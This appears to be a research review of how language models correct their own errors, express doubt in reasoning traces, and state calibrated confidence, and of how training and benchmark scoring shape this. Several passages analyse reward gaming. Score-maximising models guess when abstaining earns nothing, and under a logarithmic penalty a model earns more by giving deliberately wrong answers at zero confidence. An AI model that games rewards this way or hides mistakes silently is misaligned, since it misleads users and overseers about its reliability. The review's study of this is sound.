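"Wait" may work partly because it keeps the reply going. In Tsui's example of a failure, the model ends its turn right after "The answer is 3." It can't do that when the error is in the user's message, because it has to write a reply. The two versions therefore differ in more than who made the mistake, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. Adding a neutral word, like the "is" that Yang and Jia added, would show how much of the effect comes from continuing and how much from the hint of disagreement.

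The test also contains no correct statements, so it can't show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. For 142 of the 286 trivial questions, the model only had to choose between two numbers, so switching answers would always produce the correct one.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that inserting expressions of uncertainty into a model's working also moved it away from wrong lines of reasoning. The four open models tested still solved fewer than 40% of the problems, even when the experimenters had located the error for them. A prompt to reconsider can therefore start a correction that the model is unable to complete.

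### Why models might respond differently to their own errors

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, and counted correction markers in several datasets. In five ordinary instruction-tuning datasets, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so the difference in density is smaller than the difference in counts. Still, a model trained only on the ordinary datasets would have seen very few examples of writers correcting themselves.

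To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces containing corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76%. Part of that reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors, where its accuracy fell on two of the three sets, but most came from the model getting better at correcting its own. After its own errors, accuracy rose from 14% to 62% on the trivial set, from 2% to 36% on school maths and from 2% to 23% on harder maths. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new facts.

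This supports the idea that models rarely correct themselves because finished prose omits corrections. It is also more direct evidence about the blind spot than the spectral theory of Petrova and Vejsiu. But it doesn't rule out that models also fail to correct themselves because they take their own text as evidence, since the same training could weaken that tendency too.

The model's hidden state also differs according to who made the error. Tsui measured the average difference and used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B so that it represented its own errors more like a user's. On school maths, its accuracy after its own errors rose from 2% to 31%, still far below the 65% it reached after users' errors. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

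Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed the difference in stopping by telling the model to audit its work in every condition. They inserted a wrong claim into the model's own reasoning, and in some conditions they also repeated the identical claim as a message from the user, a calculator's output, or an entry in the system's memory. They counted only replies that explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows four of their twelve combinations of model and task, each with 30 problems.

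| Model and task | Claim only in own reasoning | Also repeated by the user | Also repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 93% |

Repeating a claim draws attention to it, which could explain the improvement. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning, and the rate rose by only about 7 points. So models respond differently to an error from an outside source than to their own, even when they have to write a reply in both cases.

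These rates come only from problems where the model had already failed to correct the claim when it wasn't told to audit its work, so they don't show how common such failures are. Because the model was then told to audit its work, the experiment tests whether it revises claims when asked.

The models improved mainly at acknowledging the wrong claim. They had often already reached the right answer without mentioning it, and repeating the claim elsewhere made little difference to their final answers. Tsui's scores count right answers, so they include these silent corrections. Readers of a silent correction see two incompatible statements and have to work out which one the model has dropped.

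Chen and colleagues also found that beginning the user's message with "Wait" gave no advantage over repeating the claim alone, and concluded that the word matters little. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because Tsui put "Wait" in the model's reply, where the model has to continue as though it had already begun to object.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Inserted errors may be unusually easy for a model to notice, because the model would have given them a low probability. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if the user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes.

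This result gives context for the 64.5% figure. These models had the knowledge to correct at least 4% to 11% of their natural errors but didn't use it. They couldn't correct the rest even when the error seemed to come from someone else, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge. Encouraging such a model to reconsider would leave most of its natural errors in place.

Yang and Jia's test avoids this problem by using the models' own wrong answers, but they kept only the answers that the model could recognise as wrong. Neither study shows how often models retract false statements in everyday use.

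Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, interpret similar results more optimistically. They let models write the first 100 tokens of a maths solution, had another model alter a number, an operation or a phrase, and let the original model finish. On school maths problems, three smaller models reached the right answer 9% to 12% of the time, compared with about 90% without the alterations. Llama 3.3 70B did so 43% of the time. In one explicit retraction, it uses an overtime rate of 1.5 and then writes "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate".

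Silver and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are more able to correct themselves than most research suggests. The examples show that the ability exists, but even the 70-billion-parameter model failed more often than it succeeded. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 89% of the time.

Reasoning models are the main exception to these findings. Yang and Jia excluded these models because they retract so often, and Tsui found that their blind spots were small or negative. In the test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 identified every wrong claim, wherever it appeared, but each condition had only 10 to 13 problems.

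Nobody appears to have repeated either main experiment on models released in 2026. One obstacle is that both require the researcher to write the beginning of the model's reply, which most commercial services do not allow. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, is among the newest commercial models Tsui tested. It recovered from 99.7% of trivial errors in the user's message but only 43% of those in its own reply. Tsui tested it without a reasoning trace, which many newer models write by default.

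### Comparison with people

Levelt's speakers corrected 46% of their wrong colour names. That rate is higher than those of the three small models in Yang and Jia's main test and slightly lower than that of Llama 3.1 70B, but the tasks differ too much to rank people against models. A speaker who says "left" for "pink" is looking at the pink dot and has only produced the wrong word, whereas a model that names Hillary Clinton has to recall where she was born to discover the mistake.

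Inserted errors resemble slips of the tongue more closely, because the model usually has the right answer available. On Tsui's trivial set, the models recovered from 50% of the errors in their own replies, close to Levelt's figure. The match is probably a coincidence, since some models recovered from almost none of the errors and others from almost all. Levelt also counted audible repairs, while Tsui counted right answers.

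People, too, are less critical of their own mistakes than of other people's. Tsui compares the models' blind spot with the "bias blind spot", the human tendency to notice biases in others and overlook one's own. A closer parallel is a 2016 experiment by the psychologist Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then to evaluate explanations supposedly written by others, one of which was secretly their own. Among the people who didn't notice, more than half rejected the explanation they had given a few minutes earlier, and they rejected it more often when it was wrong.

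## What doubt in reasoning traces shows

Ordinary models rarely retract a wrong statement unless something prompts them to. Reasoning models' traces, by contrast, are full of words like "Wait" and "maybe", but often nothing seems to change afterwards. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small reasoning models with similar instruction-tuned ones. Depending on the test, 25% to 85% of the reasoning models' responses stated doubt, compared with 4% to 28% of the instruction-tuned models' responses. Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3% to 15% of the others'.

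A trace like this reads more like a transcript of someone thinking aloud than like finished prose. Its signs of doubt can do several different jobs. In this invented example, a model counts the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are multiples of 4 or 10:

| Trace | What happens |
|---|---|
| "There are 25 multiples of 4 and 10 multiples of 10, so maybe the answer is 35." | A hedge ("maybe") on a wrong answer |
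| "Wait, is it 25? 4 × 25 = 100, so yes." | A check that changes nothing |
| "Let me check for overlap. 20 is a multiple of both, so I have counted some numbers twice." | A check that finds a mistake |
| "There are 5 of those, which makes the answer 30." | A real change of answer |
| "Hmm, let me check that. 25 + 10 − 5 = 30." | A check that changes nothing |

The trace contains one effective self-correction, in which a right answer replaces a wrong one. The checks on 25 and on the final sum are only apparent self-corrections, because they look like reconsideration but change nothing. Markers such as "Wait" and "Hmm" are a poor guide to whether a self-correction is effective, since both open checks that change nothing and the sentence that changes the answer has no marker.

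### Doubt that later steps can use

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that stating doubt helps a model reason. On this account, a model may have an internal estimate of how reliable its working is, but it generates each token from the text so far, so the estimate has no effect unless the model writes it down. Once the model writes "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", the doubt becomes part of the input and can lead the model to check its work.

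A transformer language model draws on the hidden states it computed at earlier positions as well as on the words already written. Doubt can therefore affect later text without appearing in words, although writing it down may strengthen the effect.

Kim and colleagues also prove that occasional statements of doubt are enough to bring a model to a settled answer. Let H₀ be the model's uncertainty at the start, η the level that counts as settled, ρ the chance that a step expresses doubt, and δ the least amount by which each such expression reduces uncertainty. Then

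expected number of steps ≤ (H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

If a model starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and the target is 0.5, and each step has a 10% chance of an expression of doubt that removes 0.3 bits, the limit is (2 − 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.3) = 50 steps. But the proof assumes that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty, which is the main point in dispute. A model that settles on a wrong answer would also satisfy the formula.

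Their experiments are more informative. They took incorrect solutions that two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, had written for maths problems, and cut each one off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length. The models then continued, either directly or after an inserted phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" With a phrase, they reached the right answer in around 15% of cases. Without one, the rate fell nearly to zero for solutions cut at 90%. A plain statement of doubt helped even when it did not mention checking.

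This test has the same limits as Tsui's experiment with "Wait". It included no right answers, so it couldn't show whether the phrase would also lead the model to abandon those. Part of the benefit may also come from keeping the model writing when it was about to finish.

The reverse experiment blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps", "might" and "check", in two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Accuracy fell by around 10%. The models partly got around the block by expressing doubt in other words, so the figure could understate the value of doubt. But "check" and "might" also have other uses, so blocking them may have disrupted ordinary reasoning.

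Kim and colleagues also looked at cases where reasoning models doubted themselves without a visible contradiction or failed check to prompt it. Across four models, the reasoning was wrong in only 24% of these cases. They argue that a noisy signal is still better than none, since many mistakes never produce a visible contradiction. Their argument holds if a needless check only takes extra time, but not if it leads the model to drop a correct answer.

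### Hedges as a warning

A reader may want to know something simpler, which is whether a trace full of doubt is more likely to end in a wrong answer. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, score each trace by its hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = h / (v + 1)

where h is the number of hedges and v the number of phrases that announce a check. A high score means a lot of doubt and little checking. If "maybe" is the only hedge on the list and "let me check" the only checking phrase, the invented trace scores 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.33. Without the two checks it would score 1. The lists differ between models, and a program builds each one from 90 of the model's traces without knowing which answers were right.

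Researchers tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to a right answer. Their figures imply that about 75% of the traces with at least one hedge also did. Hedges are therefore only weak evidence of a mistake, though their absence is a good sign that the answer is right.

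How often this good sign appears depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges in 53% of its traces, compared with under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models and Grok 4.1 Fast provided only summaries of their reasoning, so some of the difference may come from how the summaries were written.

The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the percentage confidence the models stated with their answers. Trace length alone had an AUROC of 0.70. Longer traces have more chances to include a hedge, and models tend to write more about hard questions, so much of the ratio's success could come from identifying hard questions.

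The result for traces without hedges also gives no information about checking, because the ratio is zero for those traces however many checks they contain. Testing whether checking resolves doubt would require comparing the ratio with a plain count of hedges, which the main comparison leaves out.

### Doubt after the answer is settled

Some expressions of doubt come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point at which a model settles on its answer in four steps:

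1. They cut a finished trace after each sentence in turn.
2. They closed the reasoning there and added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. They recorded the answer the model gave and how probable that answer was.
4. They looked for the sentence after which this probability rose the most, and called it the commitment boundary.

Suppose the invented trace gives 35 with a probability of about 0.4 after each of its first five sentences. After the sixth ("There are 5 of those, which makes the answer 30"), it gives 30 with a probability of 0.9, which rises to 0.95 after the last two. The boundary is the sixth sentence, so "Wait" comes before it and "Hmm" comes after it.

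The rise was usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS 20B's traces on one set of maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. GPT-OSS reached the boundary 43% to 68% of the way through its traces, depending on the questions, while Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23%.

Scalena and colleagues then counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. These openings were about as common after the boundary as before it, and no word's frequency changed in the same direction in all three models. A reader therefore can't tell from "Wait" alone whether the answer is still undecided.

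To test whether the text after the boundary affected the answer, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS's traces on competition maths. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary instead, the answer stayed the same in 95%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the altered later text still followed an intact solution. Changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the text after the boundary can affect the answer.

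A check that doesn't change the answer may still be worth making. A person who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has more reason to trust it, and couldn't have known in advance that the totals would agree. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may serve purposes their method does not measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

Their method leaves out traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) included such cases in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' hidden states partway through a trace. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe predicted its eventual answer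 with over 90% confidence throughout.

They then compared R1's traces by the probe's confidence. In traces where it stayed at 90% or higher throughout, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a return to an earlier step, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. They claim in their abstract that these events occur "almost exclusively" where the model's internal confidence shifts a lot. That is too strong, because if both groups had the same number of steps, about 31% of the events would be in the traces where confidence stayed high.

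The events also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. R1's reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after such a change on general-knowledge questions, but not on harder science questions. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before a change. So a trace with many reconsiderations is more likely to reflect real uncertainty, but a particular "Wait" is weak evidence that anything has just changed. This is compatible with the even spread that Scalena and colleagues found within traces.

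### Changes of approach and forced reconsideration

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set a higher bar than a marker. They counted a shift only when a model signalled a change and then abandoned one approach for another. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with rewards for right answers, tested them repeatedly during training, and had GPT-4o look for shifts in more than a million traces. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid.

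Shifts occurred in about 6% of traces. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.6% of traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 16.4% of those without. That gap is misleading because about five-sixths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which this model almost never solved either way. The results for each task are more useful:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Right, with a shift | Right, without |
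|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On crosswords, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that traces with a shift in approach were correct more often, but the difference was not significant when they compared attempts at the same clue. On maths problems, traces with a shift were correct less often. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced that gap from 18 percentage points to about 8, so much of it arose because shifts are more common on hard problems. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifting lowers accuracy, since a model may change approach because its first one is failing.

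D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also forced the model to reconsider by showing it its first answer and an instruction beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on maths but barely changed on the other two tasks. They conclude that reconsideration is useful when something outside the model triggers it, especially when the model's token probabilities show high uncertainty.

The maths result depends heavily on how often the model was wrong at first. Reconsidering turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. But the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so about 23% of each group switched. At those rates, a model that got more than half its answers right at first would have lost accuracy. The gain also includes any benefit from having a second attempt.

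### Whether the studies measure the same thing

These results look contradictory mainly because the studies ask different things of a trace:

| Study | What it examines | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Doubt that researchers add or block | Final accuracy with and without it |
| Pandey and colleagues | Hedges relative to checks | Right and wrong answers to many questions |
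| Scalena and colleagues | Words that open a reconsideration | Text before and after the answer settles |
| d'Aliberti and Ribeiro | Changes of approach | Traces with and without a change |

Stopping a model from expressing doubt can lower its accuracy even if most of its doubts don't change the answer, as long as a few lead to corrections. Hedges that appear mostly on hard questions can be a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, even if they don't help the model.

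Nyandwi and colleagues offer a way to separate these possibilities. They had Qwen3 4B solve each of 250 maths problems eight times, then compared its attempts at the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. With reasoning on, attempts with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without one. The difference between attempts with and without stated doubt was only 1 point. But across all the text-only models and questions, responses with stated doubt were right 14 points less often than those without it.

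This suggests that doubt is mostly a sign of a hard problem and only a weak sign of which attempt at it will fail. It also suggests that hedges and corrections should be counted separately. The same comparison on reasoning models that also process images gave a 15-point difference for self-correction and almost none for stated doubt. However, GPT-4o was given the right answer when it labelled the traces, which may have made it more likely to label a revision a correction when the result was right.

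The 27-point advantage may not conflict with the lower accuracy that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found after shifts in maths, because the two studies counted different things. Nyandwi and colleagues count fixing one line of working as a self-correction, while a shift requires a new approach. A model may be close to a solution when it fixes a line but far from one when it starts again. The invented trace contains a self-correction but arguably no shift.

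The definition of a shift is also so narrow that it makes reconsideration look rarer than it is. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro give two rates for DeepSeek-R1 on the same set of maths problems, 5% in one place and at most 0.25% in another. Either would be surprisingly low as a measure of how often R1 reconsiders, given that Kim and colleagues counted an average of 77 uses of "Wait" per trace in a public collection of 800 traces from R1 and related models.

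### Whether training creates the behaviour or its timing

Reasoning models may have learned to doubt and check during their extra training, or they may have learned when to use habits the base model already had. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026) by building hybrids of the two kinds of model. A program grouped the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back. For each kind, the researchers then found an adjustment to the base model's hidden state that made such a step more likely.

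The base model then wrote the solution. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, its hidden state determined which adjustment to apply. The measure of success was

gap recovered = (hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base model's accuracy)

If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap.

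The hybrids recovered about 76% on average for four models trained by reward alone, while adjusting only 5% to 12% of tokens. They recovered 11% for four distilled models, which learned by imitating another model's traces. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, and that imitation adds new ones. Their paper's title therefore fits only the models trained by reward.

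Even for those models, "already has" is a generous reading. The researchers fitted the adjustments to reproduce what the reasoning model would write next, so they may carry some of that model's skill as well as its timing. The low figure for distilled models could also mean that such adjustments capture their behaviour badly. The experiment measures reasoning as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the recovered accuracy came from doubting or checking.

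Nyandwi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the wording itself can come from imitation. They examined two versions of OLMo 3 7B that had learned from examples but had not yet had reward training. The version trained on reasoning examples corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses and stated doubt in 33.1%, while both figures were 1.0% for the version trained on ordinary instructions. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that shifts did not become more frequent as the models they followed improved during reward training. Most traces that researchers study come from models trained by imitation, reward or both, so a result for one kind may not hold for another.

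### Compared with people thinking aloud

Psychologists often ask people to say their thoughts aloud while they solve a problem. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 records of people doing this on 30 problems that models also attempted. They labelled these records and a much larger set of model traces for 28 features of reasoning, including checking a step, going back to an earlier one, and self-awareness, which they define as judging what one knows and whether one can solve the task.

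Models showed nearly all of these features. They differed from people most clearly when an attempt failed. People who got a problem wrong became less coherent and commented more on their own knowledge or ability, while the models' wrong traces stayed highly coherent. A model's trace would therefore give less warning of trouble than a person's speech often could. The models also monitored their own progress less than people did on problems without a clear goal or a single right answer.

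These labels don't count hedges or corrections. A person who says "I'm no good at these" shows self-awareness without hedging a claim, while a person who says "maybe it's 35" is hedging but may not be judging their own ability. The comparison doesn't show whether models say "maybe" or "wait" more often than people, or whether people's checks change their answers more often than models' checks do. Someone could answer both questions by coding the recordings in the same way as the invented trace.

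### From the trace to the final answer

Doubt in a trace is of little use to someone who sees only the answer, unless the answer expresses it too. Pandey and colleagues provide indirect evidence that some of it is missing from the answer. Combining their models' stated percentages with the hedge-to-verify ratio raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79. If the percentages had already included all the information in the hedges, adding the ratio should not have helped. But some of the improvement may come from averaging two imprecise measures, and in the smallest model the combination did worse than the ratio alone.

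Reasoning may also make an answer's hedges more informative. Tao and colleagues reported that GPT-5's hedges improved when it reasoned at length first. This doesn't show that the model carried particular doubts from its trace into its answer, because reasoning may improve its judgement of an answer even if the trace expresses no doubt.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) compares the content of the trace with that of the final answer. It gives models that can process images a false statement about a picture, then sorts their responses by how they handle it. In an explicit correction, the model says that the statement contradicts the picture. In a silent recovery, it uses the true fact without mentioning the false one. In another group of responses, the model builds on the false statement in the trace but not in the final answer. Because the answer leaves out a mistake that the trace makes confidently,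 this group shows that the two can disagree in substance as well as in tone.

None of these studies compares a particular hedged claim in a trace with the wording of the same claim in the answer. Pandey and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so their models' final answers were a choice and a percentage. Testing whether a claim marked "maybe" in a trace becomes "probably" or a plain statement in the answer would require answers several sentences long, with each claim matched to the place in the trace where the model worked it out.

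## What training and decoding change

Training, instructions and the way software picks tokens can all change how much of a model's uncertainty appears in its answers. Some methods only change how often the model hedges. Others bring its expressed confidence closer to its internal confidence or to how often it is right, and a few let it undo text it has already written.

### Preference training

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adjust a model toward replies people prefer. They first train a reward model on human choices between pairs of replies, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model can score any reply, developers rarely ask a person about every one.

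Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, investigated whether this process discourages hedging. They first put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. Only about 5% of the answers contained an epistemic marker when the researchers simply asked the question, but 65% did when they also asked for an expression of certainty. Boosters outnumbered hedges, and 47% of the answers with boosters were wrong, compared with 68% of those with hedges.

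The same study compared models from different stages of training. GPT-3's base version and a version trained only on examples of good replies used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained with RLHF used more boosters. The LLaMA-2 models showed a similar reversal, although the smallest chat model still used more hedges than boosters.

Zhou and colleagues tested what the training rewarded by having a publicly available reward model score answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers with boosters 0.82, and answers with hedges −1.86. Training a language model to earn high scores would therefore discourage boosters as well as hedges, which fits the shortage of both in the GPT-4 essays that Jiang and Hyland studied.

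The human choices used to train this reward model show a much weaker preference against hedges. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the replies people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Writers who don't know the answer are more likely to hedge, so people may have rejected some hedged replies for being wrong or vague rather than for hedging. Comparing pairs of replies that differ only in the hedge would be a better test of whether people dislike hedges.

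Readers trust an answer more when it leaves out hedges. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of answers, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People said they would rely on it about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or expressed certainty, and about 10% of the time when it hedged.

Overconfidence also had a more lasting effect than excessive caution. In a 50-round quiz, some people saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. They made good decisions in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the markers had become accurate. People who instead saw five needlessly hedged right answers did so in 98%.

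*MetaFaith* later tested Tulu 3 8B, a model with a separate version for each stage of training, and measured faithfulness by Yona and colleagues' method. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 by that method.

| Training completed | Faithfulness, no instruction to hedge | Faithfulness, best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of good replies | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Preference training added | 0.40 | 0.53 |
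| Rewards for checkable answers added | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The gains in the last column are very small, though *MetaFaith* treats them as steady progress. Preference training appears to change how often models hedge, but their hedges are only weakly linked to their internal confidence even before that training starts.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

Another incentive comes from the tests that developers use to compare models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

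Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. A guess earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so a model that maximises its score will always guess. If each error costs k points, the guess earns

0.2 − 0.8k

which is negative when k is greater than 0.25. For a chance p of being right, the penalty has to exceed p / (1 − p). Some school examinations with five options per question have used a penalty of a quarter of a point, which makes a random guess worth nothing on average.

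Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. They would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would deduct t / (1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it is 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Evaluators could then vary t and check whether the model abstains more often as the penalty rises.

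Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to an answer rated fair despite containing false claims.

The calculation shows what a score-maximising model would do, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from test scores. It also better explains why models fail to abstain than why they fail to hedge. A grader that checks only whether the answer is right will usually give "I think it is hockey" the same point as "It is hockey", so a model gains nothing by leaving out "I think". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hedging is another way to signal uncertainty, but they analyse only the choice between answering and abstaining. The reward models that Zhou and colleagues studied explain the lack of hedging more directly.

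### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer, and then state its confidence q as a number from 0 to 1. Its reward was

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term, (q − c)², is the Brier score, a standard penalty in weather forecasting. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

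p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term, (q − p)², is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance that the answer is right. The model therefore gets the highest average reward for an answer by stating that chance. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, stating 0.2 gives an average reward of 0.04, while stating 0.9 gives −0.45. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

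Not every penalty that encourages honest reports is safe here. Suppose the trainers replaced the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as a confident answer turns out wrong. An honest report would then earn

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. At p = 0.2 this is about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model would do better to give up on any question where its best answer had less than about a 65% chance.

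Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that normally require combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
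| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the confidence reward cost little accuracy, and the higher AUROC shows that the model did more than lower all its percentages.

The model rewarded only for right answers had information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not reflect. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on the questions it had trained on. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a similar gap. Before training, stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, estimates that a probe read from the model's hidden states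 had a correlation of 0.73. This shows that training created or exposed a useful signal, but not that the model's stated confidence improved.

*CALIBER* (2026) points out that the confidence a model should state also depends on when it states it. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts reasoning, its estimated chance of success should be 0.6 every time. After an attempt, the estimate might be 0.9 if the working went well and 0.15 if it did not. Training both estimates towards the same target would therefore make at least one of them less useful.

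Learning to estimate confidence can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), a model asked for its confidence partway through its reasoning at first used only a few levels. Training made its estimates more varied and its reasoning shorter, with about the same accuracy, although the training included no signal for when to stop. Some of the checking that Scalena and colleagues found after a model had settled on its answer may therefore be avoidable.

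### A score at the end or a marker along the way

A confidence percentage given after the answer doesn't show which step was doubtful. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model to give such a percentage and another to insert a marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable, then compared the two.

The reward for the score was equivalent to Damani and colleagues' formula. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model with that accuracy could reach a near-zero ECE by stating 36% confidence after every answer, but its Brier score would be 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.23. The trained model's Brier score was 0.166, so it had also learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones.

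In a comparison with other methods, the share of wrong answers given more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Training the model to copy target confidence levels reduced this share to between 7% and 9%, but lowered accuracy. Guo and colleagues also report a figure of 34.9% for confident errors after reward training, but it is unclear how they defined these errors. They describe both a 50% cut-off and a language model that classified the errors while ignoring the stated confidence.

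The reward for the marker depended on whether the model used it and whether the final answer was right:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0.0 |

If using the marker does not affect the answer, an answer with a chance p of being right scores an average of 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The marker therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is below about 57%. The trainers choose this threshold, and a larger penalty for unmarked errors would make the model mark more of its answers.

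After training, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably because of formatting rather than better reasoning. The grader looked for a final line containing the answer, which the trained model almost always wrote and the untrained model wrote only 58.9% of the time. Among responses with that line, about 30% of the untrained model's were right, compared with 28.5% of the trained model's.

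The markers appeared throughout the responses rather than clustering at the end, so software could act on them before the model finished. Guo and colleagues tested this by searching for evidence when a signal suggested doubt, then having the model answer again. The version with the score searched on 48% of the questions and got 41.6% of answers right. The version with the marker searched on 61% and got 40.9% right. A standard method that searched on every question got 28.4% right.

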